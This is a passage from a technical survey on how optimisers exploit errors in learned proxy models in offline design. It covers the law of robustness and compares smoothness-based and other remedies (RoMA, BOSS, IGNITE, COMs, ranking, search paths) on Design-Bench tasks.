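Bubeck and Sellke proved that fitting noisy data smoothly takes a very large model. Suppose a model with p adjustable weights fits n data points in d dimensions, and fits them more closely than the random noise in the measurements warrants. Then, leaving out constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant is at least

√(nd/p).

A model needs only about n weights to pass through n points in d dimensions, but about n × d to do so with a moderate slope. For 8,000 points in 100 dimensions, the model's steepest slope must be at least about 10 with 8,000 weights, 3 with 80,000 and 1 with 800,000.

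The idea behind the proof is easiest to see when the measured values are coin flips, +1 or −1. When the dimension d is high, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L is close to its average almost everywhere, so it is rarely near +1 at some random points and near −1 at others. The probability that a given function fits all n values is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p weights can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so p has to be at least about nd/L² for one of them to fit.

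The law applies only to models that fit noise. Synthesis software should report the same LUT count each time it processes the same assignment, so a circuit proxy given the complete assignment may have no noise to fit. Laboratory measurements and human ratings do contain noise. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level can avoid the problem.

They also derive a bound that gives the most direct theoretical support for the idea that smoother proxies generalise better. For a family of functions with slopes of at most L, the average loss on the training data differs from the average loss on fresh data by at most order L√(p/(nd)), or order 1/√n if that is larger. While the first term dominates, halving L halves the bound. The bound limits how far the test error can exceed the training error, but it does not limit the exploitation gap.

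Smoothness does not guarantee generalisation if the model's size is unlimited. Bubeck and Sellke describe a function that places a gentle bump around every data point, with a height equal to the value measured there. Random points in high dimensions are so far apart that the bumps need not overlap, so the function fits any data there perfectly, even pure noise, while its slope stays moderate. But it almost always predicts zero at a new random point. It has about nd weights for n data points in d dimensions, which makes the bound on its generalisation too weak to be useful.

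*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) extends the law to data with more frequent extreme values than Bubeck and Sellke allowed, provided the model is not too large compared with the dataset. Without that condition, the proof guarantees a slope of only about n√d/p. Under this weaker bound, fitting 8,000 points in 100 dimensions with a moderate slope might take 80,000 weights instead of 800,000. For extremely large models, Peter constructed data on which the weaker bound is tight up to a constant factor. Peter also reports that Shmalo (2026) proved the original version of the law, a conjecture about two-layer networks, up to a logarithmic factor for a broad class of such networks.

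Large models are not necessarily smooth. Peter cites 2023 work by Bombari and colleagues on networks in which the inner weights stay random and only the last layer is trained. In their setting, these networks remained sensitive to small changes in the input, regardless of network size.

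## Experiments that make the proxy smoother

Theory supports smooth proxies only under conditions that a designer can rarely check, so experiments are needed to find out whether they help. Most experiments since 2021 use the same collection of test problems, but their definitions of "smooth" differ. Some limit how fast the prediction changes with the solution, as the slope-and-distance bound requires, while others limit how fast it changes with the network's weights. In this section f is a reward again, so higher scores are better and the dangerous errors are overestimates.

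### Design-Bench

*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) collects eight offline optimisation tasks from biology, materials science, robotics and machine learning. A method receives a fixed dataset that usually excludes the best designs, such as the top half of the DNA sequences in one task, the top 20 per cent of the superconductors and the top 40 per cent of the robot bodies. The method then proposes 128 designs, and a judge scores them.

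To make the tasks comparable, Trabucco and colleagues convert each raw score y into

(y − y_min) / (y_max − y_min),

where y_min and y_max are the worst and best scores in the full dataset, including the withheld designs. A score of 1 equals the best design on record. The last two columns of the table give the best score in the data that the method receives, and the best of 128 designs from plain gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes a design in the direction that raises the proxy's prediction fastest. The figure after ± is the standard deviation over eight runs.

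| Task | Judge | Best in the data | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8: DNA of 8 letters that binds to a protein | Measured values | 0.439 | 0.977 ± 0.025 |
| TF Bind 10: the same with 10 letters | Measured values | 0.467 | 0.657 ± 0.039 |
| ChEMBL: a molecule for a drug test | Learned model | 0.605 | 0.307 ± 0.308 |
| NAS: the layout of an image classifier | Training the classifier | 0.436 | 0.433 ± 0.000 |
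| Superconductor: a chemical formula | Learned model | 0.400 | 0.518 ± 0.024 |
| Ant: the body of a four-legged robot | Simulator | 0.565 | 0.293 ± 0.023 |
| D'Kitty: the body of another such robot | Simulator | 0.884 | 0.874 ± 0.022 |
| Hopper: 5,126 weights of a robot's controller | Simulator | 1.000 | 1.035 ± 0.482 |

Gradient ascent on the proxy, with no safeguard against exploiting the proxy's errors, started from the 128 best designs in the data. On Ant, after 200 steps, all the final designs were much worse than the best starting design. On TF Bind 8, the same method more than doubled the best recorded score. Exploitation is therefore a serious problem on some of these tasks and a minor one on others.

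For ChEMBL and Superconductor, the judge is itself a proxy, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) that Trabucco and colleagues fitted to the full dataset. On held-out data, its ranking correlated with the true ranking at about 0.92 for superconductors but only 0.71 for molecules. A method can therefore do well on these two tasks by finding designs that the judge scores too highly.

The score usually reported is that of the best of the 128 designs, which is useful to a laboratory that can run 128 experiments but gives little information about the other 127 designs. An evolutionary method called CMA-ES had an average best score of 1.214 on Ant, higher than any recorded design, but its median design scored −0.045, lower than the worst recorded design. Design-Bench also omits the proxy's predictions for the chosen designs, so the exploitation gap can't be calculated from its scores.

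Some of the true objectives are rough. Trabucco and colleagues varied only the angle of one of D'Kitty's legs, and small changes cut the robot's performance sharply. A proxy that is too smooth will miss such drops.

### RoMA

In *RoMA* (short for "robust model adaptation"), Yu, Ahn and colleagues (2021) describe a two-step method for making a proxy smooth near the designs that the search visits.

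The first step, during training, adds random noise to each recorded design but keeps its score, so the network learns to predict similar values for similar designs. It also looks for the small change in the network's weights that increases the error most, and trains the network to do well even after that change. This change is limited to 0.05 or 0.5 per cent of the size of each layer's weights, depending on the task. The noise makes the proxy smoother in the input, and training against the weight change makes its training error flatter in the weights.

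The second step takes place during the search. Before each move from the current design x, the method adjusts the proxy's weights slightly to minimise

(size of the proxy's slope at x) + α × (change in its prediction at x)².

The slope is with respect to the design, so this is input smoothness again. The second term keeps the prediction from drifting, and Yu and colleagues set α to 1. The search then takes one step along the adjusted slope and repeats the process, for 300 steps in all. One reason this might help is that a slope that vanishes after a tiny change in the weights probably had little support in the data.

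RoMA also reduces its step size as the predicted score rises, down to zero once the prediction exceeds the starting score by a set number of standard deviations (at least four). This safeguard is unrelated to smoothness and limits how far the search can follow an overestimate.

Yu and colleagues tested RoMA on an earlier, six-task version of Design-Bench. The table gives the best raw score among 128 designs. RoMA's figures are averages over 16 runs, and those for gradient ascent come from earlier work.

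| | Judge | Best in the data | Gradient ascent | RoMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorescent protein | Learned model | 3.152 | 2.894 ± 0.001 | 3.357 ± 0.024 |
| Molecule | Learned model | 6.558 | 6.636 ± 0.066 | 6.890 ± 0.122 |
| Superconductor | Learned model | 73.9 | 89.6 ± 9.2 | 103.9 ± 5.5 |
| Hopper | Simulator | 1,362 | 1,051 ± 285 | 2,467 ± 359 |
| Ant | Simulator | 108.5 | 399.9 ± 4.9 | 468.5 ± 12.7 |
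| D'Kitty | Simulator | 215.9 | 390.7 ± 49.2 | 384.3 ± 51.7 |

RoMA beat gradient ascent on five of the six tasks. The gains on Hopper and Ant are the most convincing because they are far larger than the spread between runs and were measured in a simulator. The median design's score also rose, from 185 to 560 on Hopper and from 318 to 371 on Ant, though the Hopper median stayed far below the score of the best design in the data.

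These comparisons do not isolate smoothness, since RoMA also differs from gradient ascent in its step size and other details. In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues removed parts of the method, but only on Hopper. Removing the second step lowered the score, and also removing the worst-case weight changes lowered it further. Every version was trained on noisy inputs, so the experiment does not show the effect of input smoothing.

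Another of their tests comes closer. They ran the second step with only one of its two terms at a time. The score on Hopper was 2,467 with both terms, 2,183 with only the slope term, and 2,082 with only the term that penalises changes in the prediction. That last version amounts to skipping the second step, because leaving the weights alone already reduces the penalty to zero. Flattening the slope around each candidate therefore added about 385 points, or 18 per cent. The difference is 2.8 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. This is good evidence that local input smoothness can improve the true score, but it comes from one task.

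### RoMA in other hands

Three years later, another group ran RoMA on the newer version of Design-Bench. In *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tried to improve 11 methods, including RoMA, and their results for unmodified RoMA serve as a replication. The scores are again the best of 128, averaged over eight runs.

| | Gradient ascent | RoMA |
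|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.299 ± 0.037 | 0.574 ± 0.073 |
| D'Kitty | 0.871 ± 0.012 | 0.821 ± 0.019 |
| Superconductor | 0.506 ± 0.008 | 0.490 ± 0.022 |
| TF Bind 8 | 0.980 ± 0.015 | 0.665 ± 0.000 |
| TF Bind 10 | 0.647 ± 0.029 | 0.547 ± 0.011 |
| ChEMBL | 0.640 ± 0.010 | 0.633 ± 0.000 |

RoMA kept its advantage on Ant, where plain gradient ascent fails badly, but it did no better on any other task and much worse on the two DNA tasks. Something other than smoothness may explain the DNA results. For discrete designs such as DNA, RoMA searches among the internal codes of a second network, which translates a code back into a sequence. RoMA's score on TF Bind 8 was identical in all eight runs, so this network may have kept producing the same few sequences. The settings may also have suited the older tasks better. Still, the broad advantage that Yu and colleagues reported did not carry over to the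 newer tasks.

### Smoothness in the weights

Dao and colleagues' method, BOSS, makes the proxy less sensitive to changes in its weights. They define sensitivity as the probability that a small random change in the weights shifts the proxy's average prediction over the training data by at least a threshold, which they set to 0.1. Training minimises the usual error plus a penalty proportional to this probability. A second process keeps adjusting the random changes, within narrow limits, to maximise the sensitivity, so the proxy is trained against nearly the worst small changes.

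Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques*, follow a similar idea with a method called IGNITE. They consider all weight changes up to a size ρ and take the largest resulting shift in the average prediction. For small ρ this is approximately

ρ × (size of the slope of the average prediction with respect to the weights).

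IGNITE trains the proxy to fit the data while keeping this quantity below a limit. A multiplier on the penalty rises when the quantity exceeds the limit and falls otherwise.

The two papers justify their penalties differently. The argument for BOSS is that a proxy whose predictions shift easily under small weight changes is unlikely to fit the unseen part of the true objective well. The argument for IGNITE assumes that the network could represent the true objective exactly with weights close to its current ones. If predictions hardly change over that distance, the current predictions must be close to the truth. However, IGNITE's penalty covers only weight changes of size 0.05 or less, and the weights that represent the true objective may be further away. Both methods also average the change in predictions over the data, so they can miss large changes that cancel out, such as a rise of 10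 on half the data and a fall of 10 on the other half.

A proxy can be smooth in its weights without being smooth in its input. If the proxy is f̂(x) = wx + b and the recorded values of x average zero, as they do after the usual rescaling, then the average prediction is b for every w. Its slope is 0 with respect to w and 1 with respect to b. Both penalties are therefore the same for w = 1 and w = 1,000, although the second proxy is a thousand times steeper in x. In a deep network the weights interact, so the penalties may well affect the input slope, but neither paper reports by how much.

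Dao and colleagues also prove that low sharpness on the training data implies low sharpness on new data, under an assumption about how the average prediction curves as the weights change. The bound includes a term that becomes small only when the data points far outnumber the weights. It also limits only sharpness, so a proxy can satisfy it by being insensitive to changes in its weights and still be wrong.

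### Many small gains

Dao and colleagues added the BOSS penalty to 11 existing methods on six tasks, for a total of 66 comparisons. The best of 128 designs improved in 56 of them and got worse in three. The paper reports an average improvement of about 2 per cent, meaning 0.02 on a scale where 1 is the best design on record, but this covers only the 56 comparisons that improved. Over all 66, the average improvement is 0.018 and the median is 0.008.

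One result strongly affects the average gain. On TF Bind 10, the penalty raised the score of REINFORCE, a method that learns by trial and error which designs the proxy scores highly, from 0.664 to 0.964. With a simpler formula for nearly the same penalty, the score was only 0.671. Without the 0.964 result, the average gain is 0.013.

Only three of the 66 gains, including the jump on TF Bind 10, exceed the standard deviation between runs both with and without the penalty. Each of the others is weak evidence on its own, but 56 improvements against three losses would be very unlikely if the penalty did nothing. However, the comparisons are not independent, since they share tasks and settings. Dao and colleagues also used the true scores on two of the tasks to study which settings work best, although they later found the same settings with a learned judge.

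The results for designs other than the best one are different. The table counts the comparisons using the scores in Dao and colleagues' appendix.

| | Best of 128 | 75th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better with the penalty | 56 | 24 | 23 |
| Worse | 3 | 21 | 24 |
| Unchanged | 7 | 21 | 19 |

The median design was as likely to get worse with the penalty as to get better. If the penalty made the proxy generally harder to exploit, typical designs should have improved too. On ChEMBL, the median score could hardly change, because the random forest used to judge designs there gives the same score to whole groups of molecules. Ten of the 11 methods had a median of exactly 0.633 with and without the penalty.

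IGNITE's results for the best design look similar. It raised the score in 35 of 44 comparisons and lowered it in four, with 16 runs each. The average gain over all 44 was 0.015 and the median was 0.005. One of the larger gains was on Ant, where the score for gradient ascent on the lowest prediction of several proxies rose from 0.385 ± 0.067 to 0.468 ± 0.062. Dao and colleagues left out tasks that earlier work had marked as noisy, so all four tasks have exact judges and these are improvements in the true score.

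Part of IGNITE's gain may come from regularisation in general, meaning penalties that keep a network from fitting its data too closely. IGNITE's largest gain was 0.096, for REINFORCE on D'Kitty. Penalising large weights gave 0.042 or 0.052 there, depending on the formula, and a popular method that flattens the training error gave 0.079. With gradient ascent on the same task, IGNITE gained 0.005, while none of the three alternatives helped and two did harm. Large weights also tend to make a network steep in its input, so this comparison cannot separate the two kinds of smoothness.

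### Too much smoothing

Every penalty of this kind trades off against the fit to the data. Dao and colleagues tested different strengths of their penalty, using gradient ascent on two tasks.

| Strength of the penalty | Ant | TF Bind 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.299 ± 0.037 | 0.980 ± 0.015 |
| 0.0001 | 0.295 ± 0.026 | 0.976 ± 0.014 |
| 0.001 | 0.314 ± 0.034 | 0.986 ± 0.007 |
| 0.01 | 0.307 ± 0.026 | 0.967 ± 0.015 |
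| 0.1 | 0.299 ± 0.038 | 0.968 ± 0.017 |

On TF Bind 8, three of the four penalty strengths did worse than no penalty. The differences are about as large as the spread between runs, so the exact order means little, but the useful range is evidently narrow. IGNITE behaved similarly. Its best sharpness limit was 0.1, and with limits of 0.01 and 0.05 some scores fell below those of the unpenalised proxy. Dao and colleagues explain that at these lower limits the penalty dominates training and the proxy no longer fits the data well.

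This is a problem for offline optimisation, where the designer cannot measure true scores to find the right strength. Dao and colleagues suggest using another method's proxy in place of the true scores, which worked in their tests of BOSS. Yu and colleagues instead choose the largest weight change at which training stays stable.

### A correct slope instead of a small one

A proxy that follows a steep objective has to be steep itself, and the guarantee by Qian and colleagues for convex objectives requires the proxy's slope to be accurate rather than small. *Learning Surrogates for Offline Black-Box Optimization via Gradient Matching* (Hoang, Fadhel and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method, MATCH-OPT, on this idea. It proves a bound on how much a search loses by using the proxy instead of the true objective, which depends on how well the proxy's slopes match the true ones. These are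 slopes with respect to the input, but MATCH-OPT does not try to make them small.

The data contain only values, so the true slopes are unknown even at the recorded designs. However, the difference between two recorded values equals the true slope added up along the line from one design to the other. MATCH-OPT therefore takes pairs of recorded designs and trains the proxy so that its own slope, added up along the same line, gives the same difference.

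Adding up the slope exactly would give the difference between the proxy's two predictions, so the method would fit differences between values. Over all possible pairs, this is ordinary regression that ignores any constant error. Such an error is harmless, and ordinary regression can remove it too. Any further advantage has to come from which pairs the method uses and how it approximates the sum.

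Hoang and colleagues compared the slope errors of MATCH-OPT and ordinary regression on the Shekel function, a standard test function with several peaks and known slopes. They also report that MATCH-OPT found better designs than earlier methods on real-world benchmarks. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) extends the method to small datasets by training the proxy on simulated functions that resemble the data, then fine-tuning it on the real measurements.

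A controlled experiment from August 2026 supports the emphasis on accurate slopes. *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* compared training with and without slope data, keeping the network, the training procedure and the underlying search method fixed. The network normally learned both values and slopes that the search had estimated from nearby measurements. It then proposed steps, which the search accepted only if the true objective improved enough. The search accepted 70 per cent of the proposals when training included slopes and 15 per cent when it did not. The paper's explanation is that a network trained only on values can have false curvature between them.

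This is one of the few experiments that changed only one part of the proxy's training, and the effect was large. But the slope data made the proxy more accurate, not necessarily smoother. The search could also measure the true objective during the run, which offline optimisation rules out, and this check mattered a great deal. Of 117 test problems, the search solved 67 to high accuracy without the proxy. It solved 84 when the proxy only suggested steps, which were then checked against the true objective, and 65 when the proxy's slope replaced the measured one.

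### Smoothing a protein landscape

Biologists describe how well each variant of a protein does its job as a "fitness landscape", with good variants as peaks. Kirjner, Samusevich and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Protein Optimization with Smoothed Fitness Landscapes*, smooth this landscape before searching it. They treat it as a graph in which each protein is a node with a fitness value, and apply Tikhonov regularisation, a standard way of trading fidelity to the data against smoothness. In its usual form for graphs, it replaces the values y with new values s that minimise

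Σ (s_i − y_i)² + γ Σ (s_i − s_j)².

The first sum runs over all proteins and keeps the new values close to the old ones. The second runs over linked pairs and penalises differences between neighbours, with γ setting the strength of the smoothing. This is smoothness in the input, because it concerns how fitness changes between similar proteins.

Suppose four variants form a chain, each one mutation from the next, with fitness values of 1, 3, 2 and 6. A search that moves only uphill from the first variant stops at the second. With γ = 1, the smoothed values are about 1.8, 2.6, 3.0 and 4.5. These rise along the whole chain, so the same search now reaches the best variant.

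Smoothing at the same strength can also hide the best variant. If five variants in a chain have values of 1, 6, 1, 5 and 5, the smoothed values are 2.4, 3.8, 3.0, 4.2 and 4.6. The search now prefers the fifth variant, whose true value is 5, to the second, whose true value is 6. Smoothing lowers isolated peaks, which helps if a peak came from a faulty measurement but misleads the search if the protein really is that good. As γ grows, all the values approach the overall average, until the landscape no longer gives the search any direction.

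Kirjner and colleagues found that smoothing the fitness landscape improved several search methods on two proteins, green fluorescent protein and a protein from AAV, a virus used to deliver gene therapies. Their own method, which samples variants from the smoothed landscape, found some with 2.5 times the fitness of its training set.

That is a much larger gain than the typical results from BOSS or IGNITE, but a computer model scored the variants, and none were made in a laboratory. Trabucco and colleagues left a fluorescent-protein task out of Design-Bench because their learned scoring model gave most methods almost the same score, with eight of ten at 0.864 or 0.865. Their task used different training data, so this does not contradict the result of Kirjner and colleagues, but it is a reason for caution because results can depend heavily on the scoring model.

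The improvement may also have little to do with exploitation. In the four-variant chain, every recorded value was correct, and smoothing helped only because it removed an obstacle to the search. Wang and colleagues' wavy version of the clique problem similarly hindered the search, even though its values were exact at every real solution.

### Whether exploitation fell

Dao and colleagues trained proxies for the two DNA tasks with and without the BOSS penalty, then measured their errors on sequences that scored higher than any in the training data. The penalised proxies had lower errors, and proxies with lower errors tended to lead to better designs. Error on these sequences is more informative than an ordinary test error, because an optimiser searches for high-scoring sequences. But it is still an average over sequences that the optimiser did not choose.

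They also varied the number of search steps for two methods. The proxies without the penalty gave better designs at first but fell behind as the search went on. This is what we would expect if the penalty reduced exploitation, since a longer search finds more of a proxy's errors. If the penalty merely made the search easier, it would more likely help from the start.

Other results fit this explanation less well. Dao and colleagues measured how sharp the proxy was in its weights at the designs the search had found. On TF Bind 10, IGNITE reduced this sharpness by about 40 per cent for both methods, from 1.07 to 0.63 for gradient ascent and from 0.24 to 0.14 for REINFORCE. REINFORCE's score rose modestly, by 0.035, but the score for gradient ascent rose by only 0.002, far less than the spread between runs.

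Neither Yu and colleagues nor Dao and colleagues compare the proxy's predictions for the chosen designs with the true scores in their main results, so the exploitation gap remains unknown. No published experiment appears to vary only a proxy's input smoothness and report the test error, the exploitation gap and the true score together.

TF Bind 8 would suit such an experiment well, because the true value of every possible sequence is known. As with the 15-operation circuits of Wang and colleagues, a researcher could remove the effect of the search by having each proxy score every candidate. The proxies would differ only in the limit on their input slope.

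## Experiments with remedies other than smoothness

If smoothness is what protects a proxy from exploitation, methods that ignore it should do worse on the same tasks. Researchers have tested several such methods on Design-Bench, and two 2026 papers compare many of them. As before, f is a reward, and a score of 1 matches the best design on record.

### Lowering the scores that a search would find

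*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) introduces COMs, a method that lowers the proxy's scores for designs an optimiser would pick, at every training step.

1. It starts from recorded designs and takes 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current proxy.
2. It lowers the proxy's predictions at the end points, which are the designs most likely to be overrated.
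3. It raises the predictions at the recorded designs, so that the proxy does not sink everywhere, and fits the recorded scores as usual.

The loss to be minimised is

½ × average over the data of (f̂(x) − y)² + α × [average of f̂ at the end points − average of f̂ over the data].

The final search starts from the best recorded designs and also takes 50 steps, which keeps it in the region where training has lowered the predictions.

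If the proxy could set its prediction for each design separately and the end points stayed fixed, the loss would be lowest at a prediction of y + α(1 − q/p), where y is the design's recorded score, p is its share of the data and q is its share of the end points. With α = 0.5, the prediction for a design that the search never reaches would be 0.5 above its recorded score. For a design ten times as common among the end points as in the data, it would be 4.5 below. The loss therefore lowers predictions most for designs that the search often reaches but that are rare in the data, as a pessimistic method should.

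Under this simplified loss, the prediction for a design with no data can fall without limit. But a real network can't change each prediction separately, and the method also adjusts α during training. Trabucco and colleagues rescale the scores to a standard deviation of 1, then let the average prediction at the end points exceed the average over the data by at most 0.5 on continuous tasks and 2 on discrete ones.

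Trabucco and colleagues prove that, for a large enough α, the average prediction at the end points is no higher than the average true score there. The proof assumes that the proxy and the true score both have limited slopes, and that the network is so wide that its predictions change almost linearly with its weights. Because the guarantee covers only an average, the proxy's predictions for individual designs may still be too high. For the design that the final search returns, the bound has an extra term that depends on the proxy's slope and the distance to the other end points.

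The next table compares COMs with plain gradient ascent, averaged over eight runs. The only new task is UTR, which involves designing a 50-letter DNA sequence that affects protein production. Learned models score the designs for both UTR and GFP, the fluorescent-protein task.

| | Best in the data | Gradient ascent, best of 128 | COMs, best of 128 | Gradient ascent, median | COMs, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
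| Ant | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.944 | 0.134 | 0.519 |
| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.949 | 0.509 | 0.885 |
| Hopper | 1.000 | 1.035 | 2.056 | 0.092 | 0.375 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.386 |
| TF Bind 8 | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.945 | 0.609 | 0.497 |
| UTR | 0.593 | 0.695 | 0.699 | 0.593 | 0.608 |
| GFP | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.838 | 0.864 |

COMs improved the median design on five of the seven tasks, by a wide margin on the three robot tasks. The BOSS penalty had no such effect. COMs did worse than gradient ascent on superconductors and TF Bind 8, where the plain proxy already led the search to good designs.

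COMs also had the highest average score of the ten methods in the paper, 0.985 against 0.852 for the second-best, but much of that lead came from the Hopper task. Without Hopper, COMs would average 0.807 and the next-best method 0.799.

Trabucco and colleagues also tracked the true score during the search on Hopper and UTR. With the plain proxy, the score reached a good level and then fell, which is the usual sign of exploitation. With COMs, it stayed high. Oddly, loosening the limit on the end-point predictions, which makes the proxy less pessimistic, made the search more stable within the range they tested.

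### Making distant designs look average

Qi, Su and colleagues tried a milder way to discourage the search from straying far from the data in *Data-Driven Offline Decision-Making via Invariant Representation Learning* (2022). Their method, IOM, splits the proxy into two networks. The first turns a design into a list of features, and the second predicts the score from those features. A third network is trained to distinguish the features of recorded designs from those of designs that the search has found, and the first is trained to make them hard to distinguish. When the search strays far from the data, the features lose the information that separates good designs from bad ones. The predictions then drift towards the average score in the data, so the search gains little by going there.

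IOM beat COMs on four continuous Design-Bench tasks, and adding a pessimism term did not improve it further. To set the strength of the remedy without true scores, Qi and colleagues propose keeping the settings that nearly fool the third network, then choosing the one with the lowest prediction error on held-out data. Compared with tuning on true scores, this method lost less performance than the offline rules they tried for COMs and gradient ascent.

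### Ranking designs instead of predicting scores

A proxy can rank designs correctly even when all its predicted values are wrong, as proxy A does in the table of five assignments. *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (2024) introduced RaM, a method that trains a proxy to put designs in the right order. In *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (March 2026), Lyu, Tan and colleagues developed a theory of this approach and a new version of it, distribution-aware ranking (DAR).

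A design counts as near-optimal if its true score is within ε of the best possible. The ranking error is the probability that the proxy fails to score a random near-optimal design above a random design that is not near-optimal. Ranking two bad designs in the wrong order doesn't count as an error.

DAR imitates this with the recorded data. It treats the top fifth as the good designs, and 90 per cent of its training pairs consist of one good design and one from the rest. In the other pairs both come from the top fifth. The loss for a pair is

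max(0, 0.4 − [f̂(better design) − f̂(worse design)]).

If the proxy scores the better design 1.0 and the worse one 0.9, the loss is 0.3. The loss falls to zero once the better design leads by 0.4, and stays there if the lead widens. After training, DAR rescales the predictions to a standard deviation of 1, because a ranking loss does not fix their scale and the step size of gradient ascent depends on that scale.

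Lyu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the ranking error is at most

training error + complexity term + 3√(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) + L × (D_good + D_rest).

Here m is the number of recorded designs, and the complexity term is larger for more flexible proxies. D_good measures the distribution shift as the average distance the good designs in the training pairs would have to move to match the truly near-optimal ones. D_rest does the same for the other designs. L is the largest rate at which the loss can change when a design in a pair moves.

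More data of the same kind does not remove the shift. With δ = 0.05, going from 10,000 to a million designs cuts the third term from 0.037 to 0.004. But if L is 0.2 and the two distances sum to 3, the last term stays at 0.6, so the proxy could still misrank 60 per cent of the pairs. DAR is meant to reduce D_good by training on the best recorded designs.

A smoother proxy has a smaller L, so smoothness helps in this bound. But it is harder to fit a flatter proxy with a gap of 0.4 between good and bad designs, so the training error rises. The slope-and-distance bound has the same trade-off.

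Lyu and colleagues then show that D_good is at most the average distance from the near-optimal designs to the nearest data, plus a constant. This does not establish the intrinsic limit on offline optimisation that they describe, because an upper bound that grows with distance does not prove that the error must grow. The constant is also large, since the proof sets it to the greatest distance between any two recorded designs. Balkanski and Singer did prove an impossibility result, but for functions built to be hard.

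Their argument that ranking beats regression has a similar weakness. It relies on a loose upper bound on the ranking error of an ordinary regression proxy, which does not show that regression ranks badly. The bound is 8/γ² times a sum that includes the proxy's average squared error on the training data, where γ is the smallest difference in true score between a near-optimal design and any other. With γ = 0.1, a squared error of only 0.001 contributes 0.8 to the bound. The bound also leaves out distribution shift, because its proof treats the training data as an equal mix of near-optimal and other designs, while offline data often contain no near-optimal designs.

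The experiments are more persuasive. Lyu and colleagues trained proxies on the worst 60 per cent of points from the Branin function, a standard test function of two variables with three equally good optima. The regression proxy was smoothed and flattened, and it missed high-scoring regions, especially one in a corner. The DAR proxy had sharp peaks at all three optima. DAR also had a lower ranking error than RaM and regression at every tested distance from the data, although the error of all three grew with distance. The smoother-looking proxy therefore performed worse here, but this is a single function with only two variables.

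### Learning from plausible search paths

Qian and colleagues argued that a proxy needs to be accurate only on the solutions the optimiser visits. Their UGTL method (September 2026) applies this idea loosely by learning what a successful search looks like.

1. It trains ten proxies and averages their predictions.
2. It builds paths of 64 recorded designs. Each path starts at a design from the worst fifth and moves to one of up to 20 close neighbours whose score is not much below the best on the path so far. It prefers neighbours that lie in the uphill direction of the averaged proxy, but less strongly where the ten proxies disagree.
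3. It keeps the half of the paths that improve most from start to finish, and trains a diffusion model on them. This is a generator that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples, in this case whole paths.
4. It gives the generator the first half of a recorded path and asks for a second half that ends at 1.3 times the best recorded score, or 1.5 times on TF Bind 8.
5. From 1,000 generated paths it keeps the 2,048 designs with the highest predictions, sorts them into 128 clusters of similar designs, and returns the top one from each.

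Errors in the proxy can still lead to poor choices in the last step, but the designs all come from a generator that imitates recorded paths, and the clusters stop one overrated region from filling the whole batch. Selecting by cluster gave a higher average score on all five tasks than taking the 128 designs with the highest predicted scores.

Qian and colleagues also tested UGTL's paths separately. They put the paths into three older methods that learn from paths, changing nothing else, and scores improved in 13 of 15 comparisons. They also compared four ways of building paths, using the same generator for each, on two standard functions with 5 to 20 variables. UGTL's paths gave the best average result in seven of the eight cases. These tests are cleaner than most in this field and show that the choice of paths matters, but they do not measure the exploitation gap.

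### Where the smoothness methods now place

Qian and colleagues ranked 25 methods on each of five Design-Bench tasks by the best score among 128 designs, then averaged each method's five ranks. The table shows seven of the methods. The last column, the plain average of the five scores, is not in their paper.

| | Remedy | Average rank | Ant | D'Kitty | Super-conductor | TF Bind 8 | TF Bind 10 | Average score |
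|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGTL | Search paths | 3.1 | 0.958 | 0.955 | 0.535 | 0.956 | 0.674 | 0.816 |
| RaM | Ranking | 4.8 | 0.920 | 0.958 | 0.509 | 0.977 | 0.655 | 0.804 |
| MATCH-OPT | Accurate slopes | 8.7 | 0.933 | 0.952 | 0.504 | 0.824 | 0.655 | 0.774 |
| COMs | Pessimism | 10.3 | 0.916 | 0.949 | 0.460 | 0.953 | 0.644 | 0.784 |
| Gradient ascent | None | 12.0 | 0.273 | 0.853 | 0.510 | 0.969 | 0.646 | 0.650 |
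| IOM | Invariance | 14.1 | 0.889 | 0.928 | 0.491 | 0.925 | 0.628 | 0.772 |
| RoMA | Smoothness | 20.1 | 0.430 | 0.767 | 0.494 | 0.665 | 0.553 | 0.582 |

RoMA, the only one of the 25 methods built mainly on smoothness, ranks 23rd. Its trouble with DNA sequences explains only part of this low ranking, because its average rank on the other three tasks is 16.8, still behind 15.0 for plain gradient ascent. MATCH-OPT ranks sixth.

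Qian and colleagues copied most of the older methods' scores, including RoMA's, from the paper that introduced RaM, so the table doesn't retest those methods. The searches also differ in length and starting points, not just in the proxy.

DAR is missing from that table. Lyu and colleagues tested it on the same five tasks, where its average rank was 1.6, ahead of RaM at 2.6 and MATCH-OPT at 4.0. Their abstract mentions twenty existing methods, but their results table has only six besides DAR and excludes RoMA and COMs.

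An average rank doesn't show how large the differences between methods are. By rank, IOM looks worse than unmodified gradient ascent, which beats it on three tasks. But those three leads are all below 0.05, while on Ant IOM scores 0.889 and gradient ascent 0.273. A designer who can't tell in advance which kind of task they have would be much safer with IOM. On TF Bind 10, 18 of the 25 methods lie within 0.046 of each other, which is about the spread between UGTL's own runs, so most of the order there could be due to chance.

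Small gains in score can therefore change a method's rank considerably. Neither table includes BOSS or IGNITE, which penalise sensitivity to the weights. IGNITE's average gain was 0.015. If such a penalty added that much to gradient ascent's score on every task, gradient ascent's average rank would improve from 12.0 to 9.8, ahead of COMs, but its score on Ant would still be only 0.288.

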